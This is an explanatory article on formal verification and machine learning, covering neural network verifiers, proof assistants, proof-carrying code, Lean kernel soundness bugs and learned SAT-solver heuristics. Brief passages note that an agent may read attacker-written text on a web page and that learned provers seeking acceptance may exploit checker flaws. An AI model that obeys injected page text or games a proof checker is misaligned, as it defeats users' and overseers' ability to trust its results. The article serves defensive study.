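# Machine learning in formal verification, and its use to verify AI models and agents

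## What it means to verify a program, a neural network or an AI agent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as required. It needs a precise description of the system, a specification (a property written in a formal language), and a proof that the system satisfies the specification in every case the specification covers. Computer scientists have developed the method for programs since the 1960s. They now also apply it to trained neural networks, to vehicles and machines that such networks steer, and to AI agents that act through software tools. They also use machine learning models to guide the search for proofs, write proofs and verification software, and translate requirements into specifications.

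A test, by contrast, runs the system on one input and checks the output, which leaves every other input unchecked. The difference matters most when inputs are continuous. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the relative position, heading and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Infinitely many other encounters lie between any two of those, and Katz and colleagues judged the simulations insufficient to rule out faulty behavior. Their program proved, for 42 of the 45 networks, that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score in a specified range of situations with the intruder directly ahead. For another property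 it found a counterexample, an input for which a network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" but advised something else.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions automatically. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so much of the engineering goes into answering more questions without giving up soundness. Rounding can break soundness, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the soundness of their verifier because they ran it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

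Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the system on it, but they have to trust a verdict of "proved" unless the verifier also produces a proof they can check. The rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers reflect this difference. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

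### Programs, and properties that unfold in time

A finite proof can cover infinitely many executions of a program by using an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that no single step can make false. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gives the example of two processes that share a buffer with room for b messages. One puts messages in, the other takes them out, and their steps can interleave in any order. The specification requires that the number of messages n always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b, so that neither process writes to a full buffer or reads from an empty one. Lamport attaches an assertion to each point in each process, then checks that the assertions hold at the start, that each step of a process leads from one true assertion to another, and that no step of one process can falsify an assertion about the other. These few checks cover every interleaving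 of every length, whereas there are too many possible orders to test them all.

The buffer rule is a safety property, in Lamport's terms a statement that something will not happen. A liveness property is a statement that something must happen, for instance that every message eventually reaches its reader. Lamport later traced the distinction to a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd on programs that run one step at a time and then stop. Floyd specified such a program by a precondition and a postcondition. If the program starts with the precondition true, partial correctness means that the postcondition will be true if it stops, and termination means that it will stop. Lamport needed something more general because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop.

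*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized the distinction between safety and liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, such as one in which a buffer has overflowed. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, a message that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Safety proofs use an invariant, while liveness proofs typically use a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. The definitions also imply that a runtime monitor can catch a safety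 violation when it happens but can never catch a violation of a pure liveness property, because whatever it has observed so far could still be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

Two kinds of software carry out most of the mechanical steps in such proofs. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula that mixes logical connectives with, say, inequalities between numbers, and determines whether any values of the variables make it true. One component chooses which inequalities should hold, another checks whether they can hold together, and each conflict rules out some choices, until the solver finds a solution or no choices remain. To verify a property, a user encodes the system together with the negation of the property. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. The search is automatic, but a solver can handle only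 certain kinds of formula. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, lets people or programs write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step, so a reader who trusts the kernel and understands the theorem's statement can accept the proof without knowing how it was found. Proof assistants can handle almost any mathematics, but a person or program has to supply the proof.

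### A neural network small enough to check by hand

A specification for a trained network usually consists of a region of inputs and a set of bad outputs, and verifying the network means proving that no input in the region gives a bad output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel, and a bad output would be any label other than the given picture's. Researchers call this property local robustness.

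Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a toy network with two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A neuron is active when its argument is positive and inactive when it is negative. Here n1 is the neuron with argument 2·x1, and n2 is the one with argument x1 − x2. Swisa and Katz look for an input that makes y at most −0.5. One such input is x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.7, which gives the output y = −0.6. If the specification were that y stays above −0.5, this input would be a counterexample.

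The specification that y is at most 0.25 is true. When x1 is zero or less, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. When x1 is positive, n1 lowers y by 2·x1 and n2 raises it by at most x1, so y is negative. The maximum of y is therefore 0. This argument depends on noticing that the two neurons share an input, but a verifier needs a procedure that works on networks with thousands of neurons.

That procedure is bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed over the input region. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. The argument 2·x1 lies between −2 and 2, so n1 outputs a value between 0 and 2. The argument x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 1, so n2 outputs a value between 0 and 1. Hence y lies between −2 and 1. The upper bound of 1 is valid, since y never exceeds it, but it is above 0.25, so it does not show whether the specification holds. For y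 to reach 1, x1 would have to be at most 0, so that n1 outputs 0, and also equal to 1, so that n2 outputs 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

A better method keeps the link to the inputs by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Suppose a neuron's argument z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of ReLU over that range is a bent line, and the smallest convex shape around it is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and by z and above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l). For n2, with l = −2 and u = 1, the upper line is (x1 − x2 + 2)/3. For n1 the lower sides of the triangle give an output of at least 0 and at least 2·x1. Together,

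y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/3 − max(0, 2·x1)

and the right-hand side is largest at x1 = x2 = 0, where it equals 2/3. That improves on 1 but still exceeds 0.25. The real network outputs 0 at that very point, so the whole gap comes from the triangle around n2.

On large networks even the triangles take too much computation, so verifiers simplify further. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, keeps one line above each neuron and one line below it. The lower line may have any slope α between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, the verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a single linear bound in terms of the inputs, which takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. For the toy network, the upper bound is 2/3 + |1/3 − 2α|. This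 is 1 when α = 0, no better than intervals; 7/3 when α = 1, which is worse; and 2/3 when α = 1/6, as good as the triangle. Every choice of α gives a sound bound, so a verifier can safely tune the slopes with the same kind of gradient methods that train networks.

### Splitting into cases, and what it costs

Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete. A bound of 2/3 leaves the property undecided and is not evidence of a fault in the network. Branch and bound restores completeness by splitting the problem into cases and computing new bounds for each.

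A verifier can first split the toy problem on n1. If n1 is inactive, x1 is at most 0, so x1 − x2 is at most 0, n2 is inactive too, and y is 0. If n1 is active, its output is exactly 2·x1 and needs no enclosing lines. The argument of n2 then ranges only from −1 to 1, its upper line drops to (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and the bound on y falls to 1/2. This is still above 0.25, so the verifier splits again on n2. If n2 is inactive, y equals −2·x1, and if it is active, y equals −x1 − x2. Neither can exceed 0 when x1 and x2 are not negative. In all three cases y is below 0.25, which proves the property. Splitting on n2 first would have taken two cases instead of three. On real networks, the order of splits can determine whether a verifier finishes.

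A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons' states. In the version Li and colleagues present, the simplest rule halves the longest side of the input box, which in the toy network happens to give the same split as n1. A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of such boxes at once. Before any of this, the verifier runs a gradient-based search for a counterexample, since one is enough to falsify the property. It returns "verified", "falsified", or, if time runs out, "unknown".

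Verification can run out of time because a ReLU network with N neurons has up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive neurons, which Swisa and Katz call activation patterns. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to one linear formula (plus a constant) and is easy to check. The toy network has four patterns, one of them impossible. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so the number of possible patterns has about 90 digits. Verifiers avoid checking most patterns individually because they don't need to split on a neuron if the bounds show that it keeps the same state throughout the current case. In the 2017 experiments, the nested splits never went deeper than about 70. Even so, one property took four and a half days of computing in total on the 41 networks where the proof succeeded, and four more networks timed out.

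Better bounds cannot remove the difficulty altogether, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The NP-complete question is whether some input in a given region produces an output in a given (bad) set. A "yes" is easy to confirm given the right hint, and the question is at least as hard as every other question with that property. All known exact methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found flaws in that proof, repaired them, and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In their proof, the hint is an activation pattern, which records which ReLU neurons are active, so if the number of these neurons has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many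 inputs there are. The exponential time comes from neurons whose state the verifier has not determined. Many practical networks may still be manageable, but nobody can promise in advance that a particular one will be.

### Controllers in a loop

The proofs about ACAS Xu concern single outputs. Whether an aircraft that follows those outputs actually avoids collisions is a separate question, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. Answering it means verifying the network together with its surroundings. The controller reads a state, chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the state that follows x as

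x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here u(x) is the network's output, and B describes how that output affects the state. F describes how the environment moves by itself, ε is any disturbance from a permitted set, and δ is the length of a time step. Their reach-avoid specification requires that, from every permitted starting state, the system enters a goal region within T steps and does not enter an unsafe state at any step. The deadline makes reaching the goal a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, rather than a liveness property, because any failure can be observed by step T.

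The same bounding methods can be used here. A verifier can compute a box around all states reachable after one step, then start the next step from that box. But the box discards the dependence between the variables, the same loss that produced the bound of 1 for the toy network, and the slack can build up over the steps. Akinwande and colleagues instead chain all T steps into one large computation and bound it as a whole. They then split the problem into cases, using both the controller's neurons and ranges of the state.

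F is a model of the world, so the proof holds for the world only as far as the model does, and no bound can close that gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which researchers verified a robotic arm meant to grasp space debris. Requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

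### An agent's plan of tool calls

In a language-model agent, the model carries out a user's request by calling tools that search email, edit files or fill in web forms. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define a plan as a finite sequence of actions (a1, …, an) drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state in which it takes place. A specification is a rule about the sequence, for example that authentication comes before any access to data. It is usually written in temporal logic, a formal language for "before", "always" and "eventually". Checking a finished plan against such a rule is much easier than verifying a network, because there is only one sequence to check. But an empty plan also satisfies the rule, so Dantas and colleagues count a success only when the agent both completes the task correctly and follows the rule.

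The harder part is knowing what the rule should be, because an agent gets a new task with each request, whereas a collision-avoidance network always has the same one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to comment on issue 745 on the code-hosting site GitLab. The right policy lets the agent open that issue's page and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent has read text from the page that an attacker may have written.

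A proof about one plan also doesn't cover the next, since the same request can lead the model to a different plan. A proof about every plan would have to be about the model itself, and Christodorescu and colleagues hold that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. If a model blocks forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Much of the work on securing agents therefore treats the model as an untrusted component and relies on the ordinary software between the model and its tools for the guarantee.

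## Five jobs for machine learning in verification, and what each puts at risk

A machine learning model can do five jobs in verification: guide a search, propose a certificate or proof, write the verifier, supply the specification, and give the verdict. The consequences of a mistake depend on the job. The example network, with its two neurons n1 and n2 and an output y that never exceeds 0, is small enough to show these consequences for most of the jobs.

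A model that guides a search selects what a sound verifier tries next, such as which neuron to split on. In the example network, splitting on n1 first takes one more case than splitting on n2 first, but either order ends in a valid proof. A poor choice can only slow the verifier down or, at worst, make it return "unknown".

When a model's job is to propose, it gives a finished candidate to a checker. The candidate may be a proof or a certificate, which is a mathematical object whose existence proves the property. Lamport's invariant for the message buffer is a certificate, and a few checks show whether it works, no matter who thought of it. If a candidate is wrong, the checker rejects it, and only that attempt is wasted.

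Having a language model write the verifier is riskier. Suppose the model gets one sign wrong in the bound-propagation code, so that the upper line for n2 becomes (x1 − x2 − 2)/3 instead of (x1 − x2 + 2)/3. The program would then report a proof that y never exceeds −2/3, although y is 0 when both inputs are 0. The same mistake could produce false proofs about any other network checked with the program.

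A model that writes the specification can mislead engineers even when every proof is correct. If it translates "the output must not exceed a quarter" as y ≤ 2.5 instead of y ≤ 0.25, interval arithmetic proves the formula, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the output exceeds a quarter.

A learned judge is a model that gives a verdict in place of a proof. Given a network and a specification, it might output "holds" because similar pairs in its training data held. Even if it is right on 99% of test problems, its verdict doesn't prove any particular case, and its error rate may be higher on problems unlike the test set.

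### Cases that blur the division

A model's job depends on what the rest of the system does with its output. *ML + FV = ♡?* (Amrani, Lúcio and Bibal, 2018) describes several classifiers that predict whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. One solver used the prediction to guide its search, by deciding which value to try first for a variable. If the prediction is wrong, the solver tries a worse branch first and then recovers. Other researchers trained similar classifiers to decide satisfiability themselves, so a wrong prediction is a wrong answer.

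When a language model writes both a specification and its proof, the proof checker verifies only the proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2026), in *“…and the proof is checked in Lean”*, points out that the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

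That is real evidence, but only against one kind of error. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error.

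A model can also write a verifier without the usual risk to soundness. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude wrote con-leche, a new kernel for Lean, and a proof that the kernel is consistent. Lean's existing kernel checked that proof. A programming mistake by Claude would therefore have shown up as a failed proof, as it would for a model that only proposes.

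### Proof-carrying code

The case for accepting proofs from an untrusted source goes back to a problem in operating systems. An application may need to run a small program of its own inside the operating system, such as a filter that selects network packets, but nothing guarantees that the program is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the application supply a formal proof along with the code. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, developed the method in more detail.

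The host publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory a program may read. The code's producer computes a verification condition, a logical formula whose proof guarantees that the code obeys the policy, and proves it. The host computes the same formula from the received code, checks the proof against it and, if the proof is valid, runs the code without further safety checks. If somebody alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered code is safe too. Necula's packet filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones written in the interpreted language that operating systems then used for safety. The host had to trust only its policy and its proof checker, and Necula noted that a simple checker takes a couple of pages of code.

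The argument doesn't change if the producer is a language model. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a system in which AI provers write Lean proofs about cryptographic software, and conclude that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers on topics from software to chip design, also found that in the most reliable workflows, separate tools check the artifacts that models produce.

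The result is meaningful for a real system only if four premises hold. Checking a proof must be easier than finding one, the checker must be sound, the specification must express what people intended, and the formal model must match the real system.

Machine learning helps most with finding proofs. Necula named the search for strong enough loop invariants as the main difficulty in certification. The code producer could use a learned model for this search, since Necula observed that any tool is allowed, however much computation it needs.

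Checking a proof is usually much less work than finding one, but it can still take a lot of computation. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the code. For neural networks, checking may not be much less work than finding a proof, because a proof that no counterexample exists may be exponentially long.

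### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

A checker can be unsound because its logic is inconsistent or because its code is wrong. Lean's logic is trustworthy, but its code had problems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results that the logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory, with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent.

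On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

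The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type that the user defines by listing the ways to build its members. It is nested if the definition uses the type inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. For a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its data fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there. An ill-formed expression in that position was enough to make the kernel accept "False".

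Users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression. An exploit has to send the definition straight to the kernel through metaprogramming, which is code that generates Lean code. Some users therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected the idea because the kernel must not rely on an untrusted component to block bad input, and an attacker could write the compiled files directly anyway. Such bugs matter particularly for learned provers, because their failed attempts are harmless only if the checker rejects every false proof. A prover that makes thousands of attempts, with acceptance as its only goal, may find a flaw that people would not hit by accident.

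The false proof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in Rust. Nanoda did not have Lean's bug, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its author had ported that part from the official code. Separate kernels therefore add protection only to the extent that their bugs differ, and only if users keep them up to date.

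Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few axioms and derive recursive types and functions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem described something close to such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes that the system found. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second kernel would catch an error for an ordinary user. They also don't weaken Paulson's objection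 to the size of Lean's kernel.

Extra kernels also cannot protect a user from every fault in the software around them. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 in a code review and found a fault in the function that Lean uses to cut up strings. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company used this fault to make Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked, although the kernel itself was not at fault.

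By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a project with all of them. Con-leche's proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, assuming the set theory behind it is consistent, but the compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce errors. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds, so the extra check adds little time there. But de Moura says the current way of running outside kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

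### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

Even a perfect kernel confirms only the formal statement it is given. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Here the mistake makes a proof impossible, so somebody would notice. Other mismatches still allow a proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who sees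 "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about such a project: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms the proof uses, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland applied these questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved. The sample is small and comes from one site, but none of the problems found was a false proof. A language model can draft formal statements and flag suspicious ones, but a kernel cannot check whether they express the intended meaning.

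### When the model differs from the real system

Buzzard's questions are about mathematics, where a proof doesn't have to match any outside machine. Software runs on a real machine, which may differ from the one the proof describes. Necula's safety theorem, for example, is about an abstract model of a processor, so it protects the host only if the real processor behaves like the model.

The program lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, shows how this can go wrong. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes (2026) describes removing the proofs and documentation and having a Claude agent attack the code. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million runs on generated inputs, but it found that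 a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, for which nobody had written a specification.

It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes. For n close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to a small number, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then allowed a far larger read into them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime worked. A better prover would not have caught the error, because it would have started from the same assumption, but machine learning helped find it through testing.

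A neural network verifier may assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds at every step, so its result may not hold for the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) discusses an earlier attack that worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different numerical precision, and constructs attacks that work even when the precision is the same.

### How earlier surveys divided the field

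Earlier surveys sorted this research by verification technique. Amrani and colleagues selected 168 papers and grouped the uses of machine learning under satisfiability solving, theorem proving, model checking (exploring the states a system can reach) and static analysis (examining a program without running it). They also distinguished external guidance, where a model picks a strategy or algorithm, from internal guidance, where it picks the next step. In both cases, a wrong choice only wastes time. But their static analysis group also includes classifiers that label Android apps as malware, where a mistake is a wrong verdict. Grouping by technique therefore puts very different risks together.

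Stock, Dunkelau and Mashkoor (2024), in *Application of AI to formal methods*, found 457 publications from 1972 to 2023 and analyzed 189 from the last five of those years. Of these, 85 were about theorem proving, 45 about satisfiability solving, 19 about synthesis of formal models and invariants, 18 about model checking and 13 about SMT solving. Much of this work used AI to guide searches. Among the theorem-proving papers, 27 were about selecting relevant facts, 21 about proof search and 18 about generating proofs. Five of the satisfiability papers were about predicting the answer itself, which Stock and colleagues thought was at odds with the rigor that formal methods need. They found little use of large language models. Neither survey has a category for models that write verifiers.

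Neither covered the verification of AI systems. Amrani and colleagues wrote about software and hardware, and Stock and colleagues regarded the verification of AI as "the other direction" and tried to keep it out of their search results. That leaves out work that belongs to both directions because it uses machine learning to verify other models or AI agents. An appendix to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) singles out such work, including research that trains control barrier functions, which certify that a controlled system will stay out of unsafe states.

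## Learned search heuristics in solvers and neural network verifiers

The only harm a model can do by guiding a sound verifier is to waste time, so it is worth using if it saves more time than its training and predictions take. Researchers tried this early in SAT solvers, where the savings on hard problems have mostly been small. Neural network verifiers looked more promising because each step of their search takes longer, but hand-designed rules have improved enough to match learned ones there too.

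### SAT solvers and theorem provers

A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several variables to have a given value. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, in which the solver picks a variable, gives it a value, and works out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out the cause, backs up and continues. If no options remain, the formula is unsatisfiable, which in verification usually means the property being checked holds.

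In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues tried to replace this search with NeuroSAT, a graph neural network. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the neighboring nodes. In NeuroSAT, the nodes stand for the clauses, the variables and the variables' negations. Selsam and colleagues trained it on pairs of random formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differed only in a single negation. It correctly classified 85% of test problems with 40 variables, and for 70% of the satisfiable ones they could also extract a solution from the network's internal values. But NeuroSAT gave no proof when it answered "unsatisfiable", the answer that verification usually needs, and it never gave that answer with high confidence. It also performed much worse than existing solvers.

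*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (Selsam and Bjørner, 2019) adds a simplified version of the network, NeuroCore, to ordinary solvers. These solvers choose the next variable by an activity score, which counts the conflicts a variable has been involved in and gives recent ones more weight. A solver makes tens of thousands of assignments per second, while one prediction on an industrial problem can take a second or more, so the solvers use the network only occasionally. In MiniSat, NeuroCore replaced all the activity scores once every 100 seconds with scores based on how likely each variable was to appear in an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is already contradictory. The modified MiniSat solved 205 of the 400 problems from the 2018 SAT Competition, compared with 187 for the original.

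In a control experiment, Selsam and Bjørner replaced the predictions with random numbers in another solver, Glucose, and it solved as many competition problems as it had with NeuroCore. Most or all of Glucose's gain on these problems had therefore come from resetting the scores occasionally, regardless of the new values. (An earlier version of the paper reported that random scores made the solver much worse, but that was due to a programming error.) But on 303 scheduling problems from a single source, some of whose subproblems were in the training data, NeuroCore helped Glucose solve 20% more problems, while random scores made it solve 2.5% fewer. The network had learned something useful, but only about problems like those it had trained on.

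Later methods also did better on generated problems than on competition problems. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) had a network rank the variables once, before the search starts, to avoid repeated predictions. After training on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables, the network sometimes more than halved the solver's work on formulas with up to 200 variables. It made no significant difference on the 2024 competition problems, perhaps because the solver's own scores soon overwrote the predicted order. Eriksson and colleagues mention NeuroBack, which predicts an initial value for each variable, as one of the few learned methods that have sped up leading solvers on large industrial problems.

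In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) improved the training data instead. They stopped a solver at a given state, restarted it from there with several different choices, and compared the results. They trained their model to prefer one choice over another only where the comparison was clear. With at most five predictions per run, the model reduced conflicts by 21% to 44% on three families of generated problems. On the 400 competition problems of each year from 2023 to 2025, the unmodified solver solved 251, 264 and 253, and using the model increased these totals by zero, two and three.

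Language models have brought a larger gain by rewriting the solver itself. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe agents that started from five solvers from the 2024 competition and revised the code over 70 cycles. Their best version solved 347 problems from the 2025 competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same machines. The resulting solvers are ordinary C and C++ code, so they run without waiting for a model's predictions. But a coding mistake could produce a wrong answer, so Yu and colleagues checked the solvers' answers and proofs, and discarded four versions that failed. For a new problem, a user would still need to check the proof of an "unsatisfiable" answer.

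Theorem provers have a related problem called premise selection, which is choosing the known facts to use in a proof. A prover may have a library of thousands of facts, and every irrelevant one adds useless steps to the search. One hand-written method prefers facts that share rare symbols with the goal, and researchers have also trained models to select facts. Leaving out a necessary fact can make a proof impossible, but it can't make a false statement provable, because anything that follows from some of the facts also follows from all of them.

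Selsam and Bjørner applied the same idea in a small experiment on graph coloring. They gave the solver Z3 only the clauses that a network ranked as most likely to be in the unsatisfiable core, and doubled the number of clauses until they included the whole core. The speedups were almost unlimited, but real problems rarely have such small cores. Premise selection remained a common research topic, but language models that write whole proofs now choose facts as they write.

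### Choosing which neuron to split

A neural network verifier makes a similar choice whenever it splits on a neuron. In the example network,

y = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that y is at most 0.25, and before any split the best bound is 2/3.

Suppose the verifier first splits on n2, the neuron with argument x1 − x2. If n2 is inactive, it outputs 0, and n1 can only lower y, so y is at most 0. If n2 is active, x1 is at least x2 and therefore at least 0, so n1 is active too. Then y equals −x1 − x2, which is at most 0. The proof is complete after these two cases. Splitting on n1 first takes three cases, because the upper bound on y when n1 is active is still 1/2, so the verifier has to split that case again on n2.

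A simple rule can choose the wrong neuron. Polarity, for example, prefers the neuron whose argument has the range most evenly balanced around zero. It would choose n1, whose argument ranges from −2 to 2, over n2, whose argument ranges from −2 to 1.

Strong branching is more reliable. It tries every possible split, computes the new bounds, and keeps the split that improves them most. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, measure the improvement as

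m = (min(l1, 0) + min(l2, 0) − 2·l) / (−2·l)

Here l is a lower bound on the safety margin before the split, and l1 and l2 are the lower bounds in the two cases after it. A negative bound means the verifier has not yet proved the property. In the example, the margin is 0.25 − y, so l is 0.25 − 2/3 = −5/12. Splitting on n1 gives bounds of 1/4 and −1/4, so m = 0.7. Splitting on n2 gives 1/4 in both cases, so m = 1, the highest possible value, and strong branching would choose n2. But strong branching has to compute two new bounds for every candidate, and a large network can have thousands of candidates.

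The best split also depends on the property. Swisa and Katz use the same network to look for an input that makes y at most −0.5, and here it is better to split on n1. If n1 is inactive, y is 0, which immediately rules out half of the input region, while neither case of a split on n2 rules out anything. A fixed ranking of neurons would therefore not be enough, because a good rule has to depend on the property and the current bounds.

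### Imitating strong branching

Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to predict which splits strong branching would favor, without computing all the bounds. The graph is the network being verified, with inputs, hidden neurons and outputs as nodes and weights as edges. Each node starts with information such as its current bounds and bias. The model first updates the nodes layer by layer in the forward direction, following the way bounds propagate. It then updates them backward, which lets a neuron's score reflect its effect on later layers. Finally, the model scores each candidate, and the verifier splits on the one with the highest score. Because the same update rules apply to every neuron, the trained model can also work on networks of other sizes.

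The training data came from attempts to prove local robustness for 565 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Full strong branching would have been too slow, so Lu and Kumar tried only a subset of the possible splits at each step. As a safeguard, the verifier falls back on a fast hand-designed rule if a predicted split improves the bounds too little. Without this fallback, one poor choice tends to lead to others, because the model's inputs for the two new cases are much like its inputs for the old one.

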